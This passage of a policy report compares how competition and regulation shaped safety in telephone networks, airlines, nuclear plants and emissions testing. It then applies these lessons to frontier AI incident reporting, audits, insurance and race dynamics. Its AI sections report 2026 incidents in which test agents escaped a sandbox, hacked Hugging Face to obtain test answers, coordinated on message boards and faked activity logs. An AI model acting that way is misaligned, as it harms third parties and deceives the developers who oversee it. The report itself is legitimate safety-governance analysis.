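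Engineering practice seems the strongest explanation for the network's reliability, because duplicated equipment, self-checking software and constant monitoring remained in use after the break-up, and outages caused by software errors in 1992–94 were usually short. But much of the equipment, and many of the people who ran it, came from the old Bell System, so reliability after the break-up may have depended on what the monopoly had built. Companies did not have to report outages to the FCC before 1992, so there is no comparable record from the monopoly years to show whether reliability rose or fell. The FCC also replaced the profit rule with a cap on AT&T's prices in 1989, and economists have since studied how such caps affected telephone quality.

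Human error still caused outages under competition. In September 1997 an employee loaded the wrong data into a signalling processor and disabled AT&T's toll-free service for 90 minutes, according to *Critical Infrastructures You Can Trust*.

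## Statistical studies of competition, profit and safety

The Bell System was a single company, so nobody can tell how reliable its telephones would have been with competitors or under different profit rules. Economists can make better comparisons among airlines, power plants or inspection stations, because there are many of each, and some become more profitable, change owners or gain rivals while others do not.

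### Profit margins and airline accidents

Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, describes an airline's expected safety cost per flight as

*C*(*S*) = *e*(*S*) + (1 − *S*)*D*,

where *S* is the chance of avoiding a crash, *e*(*S*) is the cost of prevention and *D* is what a crash would cost the airline. The total is lowest when the last dollar spent on prevention saves a dollar of expected crash costs. An airline has reason to spend at least that much even if passengers never notice. But the owners of a nearly bankrupt airline can lose only what they have invested, so a crash may cost them much less than *D*. An airline that cannot borrow may also put off maintenance that would have paid for itself.

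Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether profitability affected safety at 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) with its accident rate the following year, so that losses caused by a crash would not be mistaken for its cause. She also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and industry-wide changes.

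A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that was a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. Only about one in eight accidents in her data was fatal.

The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% range just includes zero. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline's good years with its bad years. That comparison removes lasting differences between airlines, such as consistently better managers, though a change of managers could still have affected both profit and safety.

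Smaller airlines seemed to account for most of the effect, and the largest showed no clear link between profit and accidents. Rose suggests that large airlines could raise money more easily or that the FAA watched them more closely. The difference between large and small airlines was clearer for incidents, which are hazardous events that don't result in an accident. For the smallest airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. The largest reported more incidents when their profits rose, which may partly reflect their willingness to report.

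Madsen's later study covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, his university, it found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, and less likely when they were far above or below it. Managers just short of a target may be tempted to spend a little less on safety. Rose and Madsen could both be right about healthy airlines, because Rose measured how profitable an airline was and Madsen measured how far it was from its own target. But Rose's results suggest that airlines in serious financial trouble are more dangerous, while Madsen's suggest they are safer.

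### Airline safety after 1978

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, limited competition between American airlines on fares and routes. Congress then let airlines compete, while the FAA continued to regulate their safety. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviewed the studies that followed. The accident rate was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before, roughly in line with the trend since 1955.

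The rate of accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71% at the established airlines, which suggests that they had not economised dangerously on maintenance. One study followed 42 jet engines and found that airlines left more time between workshop visits, but that the engines were no more likely to shut down.

Deregulation affected every airline at once, so these studies had no comparable group of airlines still under the old rules. Their results make it unlikely that safety declined much, but they cannot show whether it would have improved faster without deregulation.

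The record of new airlines is harder to interpret. Barnett and a colleague calculated that passengers on established airlines had a 1 in 11.8 million chance of dying per flight in 1979–86, compared with 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones. The risk on the new airlines was almost fourteen times as high, but this comparison is based on three fatal accidents. Most studies that counted all accidents found that new airlines did no worse, and one found that they had about half as many accidents per flight as established airlines.

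Competition also changed how people travelled. Rose's review estimates that on 60 routes where small commuter airlines replaced jets, the risk was about 0.87 deaths per million trips on the larger commuter airlines, compared with 0.60 on jets and about two for driving. The switch to commuter airlines therefore slightly raised the risk for passengers who had flown by jet and greatly lowered it for those who had driven.

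### Selling half of America's reactors

Reactors provide a better comparison because only some of them changed owners. Utilities under rate-of-return regulation had run American nuclear plants for decades. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities transferred almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some people feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

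Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a method called difference-in-differences to see whether they did. It measures how much the sold reactors changed, then subtracts the change at reactors that utilities kept:

effect = (sold after − sold before) − (kept after − kept before).

Suppose unplanned shutdowns fall from 10 to 6 at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others. The estimated effect of a sale is −4 − (−2) = −2. Subtracting the second change removes nationwide improvements, such as those from the industry's inspection body, INPO. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if no utility had sold a reactor. This is plausible here because state electricity laws largely determined which reactors were sold.

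The table uses figures from the version of the study in Hausman's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013). The ranges are calculated from her standard errors. "Power disturbances" are unplanned shutdowns and other unplanned changes in power. "Serious enforcement" covers the NRC's formal violation notices, fines and orders.

| Measure | Change after sale | 95% range | Change for the same output |
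|---|---|---|---|
| Power disturbances | −17% | −36% to +6% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −77% to +25% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement | −35% | −60% to +6% | −42% |

The last column adjusts for output because the sold reactors ran more, which gave them more opportunities to have a fire or a sudden shutdown. With this adjustment, the falls in power disturbances and enforcement are statistically significant at the 5% level. Workers' radiation exposure also fell, but that estimate is very uncertain. The results are good evidence against a large decline in safety and weaker evidence of an improvement.

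The reactors that utilities later sold had been getting worse on the enforcement measure before the sale, so some of their improvement might have happened under the old owners too. But if the new owners shared better methods with the utilities, the reactors the utilities kept would also have improved, and the comparison would understate the benefit of the sales.

### Why a shutdown hurts the owner

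Most of a nuclear plant's costs come from building it, so its owner wants to run it as much as possible. Hausman cites running costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for fossil-fuel steam plants. If a fossil-fuel plant sets the market price, a 1,000 MW reactor earns about $450,000 a day above its running costs. A company selling at market prices loses that money when the reactor stops, whereas a regulated utility could often buy replacement electricity and pass the cost on to its customers.

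Maintenance that prevents a pump from failing can therefore protect both profit and the public. But some maintenance requires a shutdown, so a company might postpone it to keep selling electricity. Poor security or badly stored spent fuel could also be dangerous without reducing output. Hausman stresses that the incentive depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. The incentive may also weaken when a plant is about to close permanently, because the owner has little future income to protect.

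None of Hausman's measures directly records the chance of a severe accident. Counts of lesser events can also rise because people report more of them. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear stations made managers comply better with reporting rules but did not make them take more care over safety. Hausman reduced this problem by choosing measures that are hard to hide, since inspectors can see from the electricity meter when a plant loses power.

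### The dispute over the reactor results

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated Hausman's analysis of power disturbances after correcting what they considered problems with its data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman had already found that removing any single year made little difference, but Lei and Tsai removed two together.

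In *Comment*, Hausman (2019) replied to the issues they raised. The dispute weakens the claim that sales reduced power disturbances, but even a finding of no clear effect contradicts the fear that safety would collapse. An improvement that depends on two years of a 22-year record is also a weak reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors that were reviewed for longer before receiving an operating licence later reported fewer safety events. Longer reviews may have uncovered more faults, but reactors that took longer to license may also have differed in ways the study did not control for.

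### Separating consolidation from the end of price control

Ownership consolidated as reactors were sold. Most utilities had owned one or two reactors, but by 2011 three companies controlled more than a third of American nuclear capacity. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) associates the sales and consolidation with a 10% gain in operating efficiency. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011) gives the gain as 10 percentage points. Most of it came from fewer and shorter shutdowns. Part of it may have been recovery from the late 1990s, when long shutdowns at a few plants lowered the sold reactors' output.

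A company with many reactors can move specialists between them. Entergy, one of the larger buyers, flew an expert and his equipment from one plant to another to repair a generator. But the new owners also had more to gain from a quick repair because they sold power at market prices. A reactor usually changed owners and began selling power at market prices at about the same time, so the data cannot cleanly separate the effects of the two changes.

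Hausman looked for a separate effect of consolidation by counting how many reactors each plant's parent company owned, and generally found none. That does not rule out a small benefit, since dangerous events are rare and companies were already sharing lessons through INPO.

Deregulation also does not fully explain how well reactors run. Benson's *Unbundling the Atom* (2019) found large and lasting differences in reliability between countries, with American plants well ahead of those in other highly developed economies.

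Mergers can bring their own risks while under way. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* describes a study of American airlines and railways and British nuclear power. The study found no widespread safety failures after deregulation, but warned that rapid job cuts and reorganisation could make the transition dangerous. A study that averages over many years could miss such a short period of danger.

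### Price caps and telephone service

Price caps gave telephone companies a stronger reason to cut costs than rate-of-return regulation had, because a company under a cap keeps what it saves until the regulator next changes the cap. It can save money by working more efficiently, but also by making customers wait longer for repairs. In comparisons of American states, service improved on some measures and got worse on others. Some states set service standards when they introduced a cap, so the effect of the cap alone is hard to measure.

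A telephone company also has less incentive than a reactor owner to prevent failures. It still collects most of its monthly charges while some lines await repair, whereas a reactor earns nothing from electricity sales while it is shut down.

### When customers want a lenient inspector

Competition clearly harmed vehicle emissions testing in New York State. Private garages do the tests, and many also repair cars. A driver wants the car to pass, and a garage that fails it may lose years of repair work.

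*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Leniency increased with each additional competitor up to the sixth, though by less each time. New garages, which had few regular customers, were especially lenient.

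Drivers in crowded markets might have had cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues also compared types of test. Mechanics can cheat on the older exhaust test by temporarily adjusting the engine or testing a different car. In 2004, New York introduced a computer-based test for cars from the 1996 model year onwards. Competition increased leniency most for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, and cleaner cars alone would not easily explain that pattern.

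Competition does not always encourage cheating. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes a strong emotional reaction. Garages have little room to specialise because every customer wants the same certificate, and passing a car that pollutes slightly too much may not feel very wrong.

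The reactor and emissions studies reached different results largely because a reactor owner loses money in a shutdown, while a garage can lose a customer by honestly failing a car. Rose's findings suggest that a company also needs enough money to act on a good incentive. The evidence that consolidation helped reactors run more is stronger than the evidence that it made them safer.

### The missing comparison of manufacturers

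None of these studies measures how concentration among the makers of dangerous equipment affects safety. The airlines bought aircraft from the same few manufacturers, and the reactors kept their original designs when their owners changed. A similar study of manufacturers would need many comparable markets that differ in how many manufacturers they have, but large airliners are sold in a single world market.

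Share prices give some indirect evidence of whether the market punishes a manufacturer after a crash. Rose reports that McDonnell Douglas lost about 10% of its market value in the first four days after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, and about another 10% when the FAA grounded the model. But its shares barely reacted to a DC-10 crash at Sioux City in 1989, and a study of 19 crashes involving aircraft failures found no statistically significant losses for Boeing or Lockheed. Investors in 1979 may have feared the FAA's response more than the loss of airlines' trust. Airlines still had at least three makers of large jets to choose from when all these crashes happened, so a third manufacturer would not necessarily make the market punish unsafe designs more reliably.

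## Incident reporting, inspection and insurance among frontier AI developers

The United States has no AI regulator that could take a model out of service the way the FAA grounded the DC-10. Oversight of frontier AI developers depends on a few state laws, the European Union's AI Act and the companies' own promises. Two incidents in June and July 2026 tested how much these arrangements reveal when something goes wrong.

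Both incidents involved AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and 700 joined the attack.

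KQED reports that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible.

In June, OpenAI's agents had also gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported this to the Australian government in September.

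### What developers must report

American airlines must immediately tell the NTSB about accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a flight-control failure, even if nobody is hurt. AI laws reproduce only parts of aviation's system.

| | American aviation | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Accidents and listed incidents, immediately | "Serious incidents", without undue delay | "Critical safety incidents", within 15 days |
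| Investigator | NTSB, independent of the regulator | The AI Office, which is also the regulator | No specialist body; the attorney general can sue |
| Binding fix | Airworthiness directive | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | A court order, if a lawsuit succeeds |

Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way as California's law, SB 53, although New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

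The Hugging Face attack caused no injuries and little financial loss, so only the fourth category could apply. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. But it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, or whether a break-in that did little damage made a catastrophe more likely. On 10 August a state emergency-services official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

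Later that month METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published their findings. According to Mission Local, the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the argument that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it does not settle the question about catastrophic risk. Before this evidence was public, California had ruled out a duty to report.

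Arnold and Llerena criticise the law because developers must understand an incident before they know whether to report it, even though reports are meant to help people understand what happened. They want developers to report unexpected behaviour and failed safeguards before anyone is hurt, including in models not yet available to the public. Aviation's experience supports their view, since a rule that required reports only after serious harm would not have covered the Eastwind flight that helped explain the 737 rudder crashes.

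OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the bill (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California receives some information about unreleased models. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using models internally. However, a developer that makes fewer assessments may have less to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can discourage careful assessment unless the law also sets a minimum standard.

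### Reporting in the European Union

The AI Act also leaves developers room to decide what counts as a serious incident. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the attack but may not cover future incidents.

OpenAI also filed a report about a German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers found that 3,103 agents had used the wiki as a message board, making 14,666 edits between May and July, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the episode met the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept working. Yet OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems,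 according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

The AI Office has more power to get answers than California's emergency-services agency. It found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the summer's incidents insufficient and formally requested more, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. If it does, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Hennis, or $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion. By comparison, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million after the door-plug accident.

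The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, comes closer to aviation's practice of studying the precursors of accidents. Under the Code, developers should reconsider their safety measures after near misses as well as serious incidents. It also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But its reporting commitment covers only serious incidents, so developers may never learn of each other's near misses.

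### Who investigates an AI incident

OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine the Hugging Face attack, but it set limits. Their investigation covered the 18 days starting 26 June, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards or its response had worked.

The NTSB decides for itself which questions to investigate. Under terms like OpenAI's, it might have explained how the Alaska Airlines door plug came loose without investigating why nobody had documented its removal.

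California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public. The attorney general's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. The suit mentions 80 known incidents, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. OpenAI replied that it had worked thoroughly and openly to understand its models' behaviour and that the suit singled it out for a problem all the major developers face.

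A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents, but it also gives the company reasons to say as little as possible. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits, so manufacturers risk less by cooperating with its investigators. AI developers have no comparable investigator.

The Medicare incident also raises a problem of jurisdiction. When a Boeing crashed in Ethiopia, Ethiopia investigated and American investigators took part. No international agreement gives Australia a similar right to examine what happened inside OpenAI. Even a stricter version of SB 53 would send reports to a California agency, which might not tell Australia. Arnold and Llerena want governments to share such information, and note that the AI Act lets the EU do so with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

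Having few developers should make incidents easier to investigate, because a small permanent team could get to know each company's systems. But it also makes anonymous reporting harder. The airlines' data-sharing programme, ASIAS, can hide the source of a warning among dozens of airlines. With five developers, competitors could often guess which one had the problem.

### Whether AI developers could inspect one another

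Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology argue that AI has far more uses and changes faster. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and concluded that these differences can make a comparison more informative by helping to show which policies would fail. INPO, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another, depended on several conditions that AI developers only partly meet.

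The utilities feared that one accident would close all their plants. If five AI developers were equally likely to cause an accident that would stop them all, 80% of each developer's risk would come from the other four. But it is not clear that an accident at one developer would stop the others. California sued only OpenAI, and customers who lose confidence in one developer can turn to another. Some consequences have affected more companies. The EU had sent information requests to more than 30 AI providers by September, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several companies. These actions are still much less severe than the halt in reactor licensing after Three Mile Island.

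Competition is a greater obstacle because AI developers, unlike the utilities, compete for the same customers with models they designed themselves. A visiting engineer from Google could learn valuable secrets at OpenAI. A larger industry could supply inspectors who didn't work for direct competitors, but frontier AI has few such people. Neutral staff could do the inspections instead, as MITRE handles the airlines' data, but they would lack the experience of someone who does the same job at another developer.

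INPO also had an insurer and a regulator behind it. American AI developers have neither kind of pressure behind a critical peer review.

### Proposals for industry bodies

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, already coordinates some work on managing risk. Simpson and colleagues drew eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and used them to make five recommendations for bodies like the Forum and two for national regulators. They see voluntary initiatives as a way to use the companies' expertise without overburdening them.

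After the Hugging Face attack, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, responded in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* that such initiatives cannot replace government oversight. It wants Congress to require safety tests, independent audits and incident reports, and to let regulators remove dangerous systems. Management at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant changed only after the NRC stepped in, which supports the group's argument about enforcement. But INPO's criticism of the plant operator's executives shows that an industry body can contribute too.

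Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes a system modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Congress would require every frontier developer to join a similar body, built from the Frontier Model Forum. The members would help write its rules, and a new agency would have the final say. Minor changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, but the agency could suspend them afterwards.

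For example, if a model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to complete further tests before releasing it. If the developer released it without completing them, the body could suspend the model and fine the company. Compulsory membership would keep careful developers from losing business to ones that skipped the tests. A law could also protect the companies from antitrust claims when they agreed on standards.

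FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while Thomas expects the AI body to have perhaps a dozen. An agency could watch a dozen closely, but each member would have much more influence over the rules than a FINRA member has. Thomas would therefore give independent directors a strong presence on the board and protect whistleblowers. He thinks the rules would do little to keep out new competitors, since a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. But Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition.

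### Auditors chosen by the developer

An outside evaluator has the advantage of not working for the company it checks, unlike the Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the FAA. But the FAA controls what it delegates, whereas an AI developer usually chooses its own evaluator and negotiates what the evaluator may see.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. They propose four levels of assurance:

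- The first matches the best current practice, which mostly examines particular systems and relies heavily on what the company says.
- The second gives auditors more private information and covers the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommend this soon for the leading developers.
- The third and fourth would take less on trust, but they are not yet feasible. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

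Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. A separate body would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have experience of auditing and also a stake in its expansion.

With few developers, it is practical to audit all of them, but the auditors can become dependent on them. An auditor with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income by offending one. Paying auditors from a common fund could reduce that pressure if an outside body assigned them.

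A developer could also let evaluators work permanently inside the company, where they would see more than on a short visit, but they might still fail to check the right things. For example, FAA audits of Boeing's 737 factory reported no problem with its records of parts removals in the year before workers left out the door plug's bolts. Evaluators would also have to keep up with changes to the models, which can make an audit out of date within days or weeks.

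An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to undergo an audit every year, after a delay to let the auditing industry grow, according to another State Assembly analysis. The final law dropped the requirement. Illinois has since passed an audit law, but Arnold and Llerena warn that some state laws limit how agencies can share what they learn about models used inside a company. A state office could therefore be unable to share a finding that has implications for national security.

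### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor would then test the arrangements, and an independent board committee would make sure the company fixed any problems.

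The accord resembles delegated aircraft certification, but it is voluntary, names no agency to fill the FAA's supervisory role, and sets no detailed standards for the audits. With so few companies, it was easy to bring them together to agree on a page of commitments, but someone still has to decide what counts as a satisfactory audit.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by that January date. A federal task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report should be due at about the same time.

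Existing law may give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating possible deceptive practices, so a company that advertised an audit it never had could be taking a legal risk. Some voluntary commitments may also carry legal weight under SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, which may have violated the law (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). But companies can respond to that risk by making fewer or vaguer promises.

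### What an insurer could and could not do

Insurance can make companies more careless because the insurer pays for their accidents. It improves safety only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh that effect. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance could improve safety in frontier AI, partly because a developer may be unable to pay for the worst accidents it could cause.

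Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. A precaution costing $100 million a year would halve that chance and reduce the expected damage by $250 million a year, so society would gain. But the company can lose only its $50 billion, so its expected loss would fall by just $25 million a year, and it would have little financial reason to pay for the precaution.

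An insurer covering the full $500 billion could reduce the premium by up to $250 million in return for the precaution, but no private insurer could offer that much cover. Each American nuclear site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, and a policy of that size would justify a discount of $250,000. Insurers would therefore have to influence developers mainly through inspections and policy conditions, as nuclear insurers do when they use INPO's standards.

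Trout recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers, that would insure only catastrophic risks. He expects governments would have to require developers to buy the cover and stop each developer from setting up its own insurer. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research.

The owners of a mutual insurer with few members would watch one another closely but be less able to share a loss. The nuclear industry's liability pool spreads about $15 billion over 95 reactors. Five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount, and if the one that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other four would pay more. Each developer would bear a fifth of the cost of another's accident, compared with about 1% for the owner of a single reactor, so it would have a much stronger reason to demand safer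 practices.

The insurer would also have to set prices without a long record of accidents. Thomas points out that cyber insurers struggled for decades because information about their customers' risks was private and soon went out of date. They have recently reduced losses, mostly by requiring customers to take familiar precautions such as installing software updates promptly. An AI insurer could start the same way, by refusing to cover a developer until outside experts had tried to break out of its test environment.

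## Rivalry, shared defects and hard-to-replace suppliers in frontier AI

Safety measures that delay a new model put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals do not also slow down. Boeing faced similar pressure in 2011, when it dropped its plan for a new aircraft because airlines could already order the A320neo. Economists have begun to model this pressure among AI developers.

### Why more firms may mean less safety

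*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed. A simplified contest shows part of the reason. Suppose firms together put 100 units of resources into speed, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of that total. With two equal firms, a firm that moves one more unit from safety to speed raises its chance by about 0.5 percentage points. With five equal firms, the same move raises its chance by about 0.8 points, because more of the gain comes from rivals.

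If there are enough firms, they race to build AGI even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe would cost every firm $300 billion, and the risk is 30%. The winner expects to lose $20 billion, but a firm that stays out while another wins expects to lose $90 billion. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be the winner.

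Giving each firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also reduce the risk, because they have more computing power to use for safety, but in a crowded market it increases the risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. If one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and a cautious public project could have a similar effect.

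Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives each lab its own computers instead of dividing a fixed supply. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. For equally matched labs, the threshold is

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *V* is the cumulative hazard that the extra month removes, *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate. The prize for commercial leadership is a share π of what the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning it. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. For three labs the threshold is 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule that sets the same pace for all of them.

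The table shows the results for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field.

| | Computing power spent on making models more capable | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
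| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on the race. If the risk starts at 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. The effect of adding labs also depends on the assumptions. If every new lab adds its own danger, each lab may race less hard, although the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

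### When two rivals hold back

The 737 MAX shows that reducing an industry to two firms does not end a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when two firms would restrain themselves. In their model, safety improves at a steady rate, and if either firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high the leader waits for safety to catch up. In between, either outcome is possible. Even when the leader waits, a firm that has fallen behind keeps racing until it draws level with the leader.

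Boeing was behind Airbus in 2011. But the crashes hurt Boeing far more than Airbus, so the two companies did not face the shared danger that produces restraint in the model. AI developers would share the consequences of a very large disaster, though perhaps not those of a smaller one.

Regulation can also hold rivals back. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, describes a study in which the policy analyst Will Hunt found little evidence of a race to the bottom in aviation's use of AI. Airlines had thin profit margins and good reasons to automate, but the industry used AI for jobs such as planning routes and predicting maintenance rather than for flying. Certification was slow, there was no agreed way to show that such systems were safe, and a crash could ruin a company's reputation. Hunt (2020) argued elsewhere that well-designed regulation would speed up adoption.

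A frontier developer does not need the equivalent of an aircraft type certificate to release a model in the United States, so frontier AI lacks the main restraint that slowed aviation. As the Boeing 737 MAX showed, certification restrains a company only if the regulator understands what it is approving.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

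*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge such changes. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from research on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. NASA had seen damage to the space shuttle's seals on earlier flights, but because those flights returned safely, it came to treat the damage as acceptable. Barkett and colleagues find four causes of this kind of drift in the shuttle, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters: pressure to deliver, false confidence from past success, information that does not reach decision-makers, and regulators that lose their independence. Because all three cases are disasters, they show how drift happens but not how often it leads to disaster.

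They suggest examining a company's successive safety policies. If the changes follow new safety information, the company is probably learning, but if they follow competitors' moves, it is probably drifting. Anthropic's revision looks more like drift because its new condition refers to competitors. But one revision is weak evidence, and the company had a reasonable argument for it. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule while the others respond as they like, the risk falls only from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve.

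OpenAI paused training after learning of safety problems with its agents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes this pause to an agent that contacted an outside chatbot during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government websites over the summer.

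A leading developer can therefore stop work while its rivals continue. But OpenAI stopped only after something had gone wrong, and its first pause was far shorter than the gap of more than four years in Gan's table between racing and a common rule.

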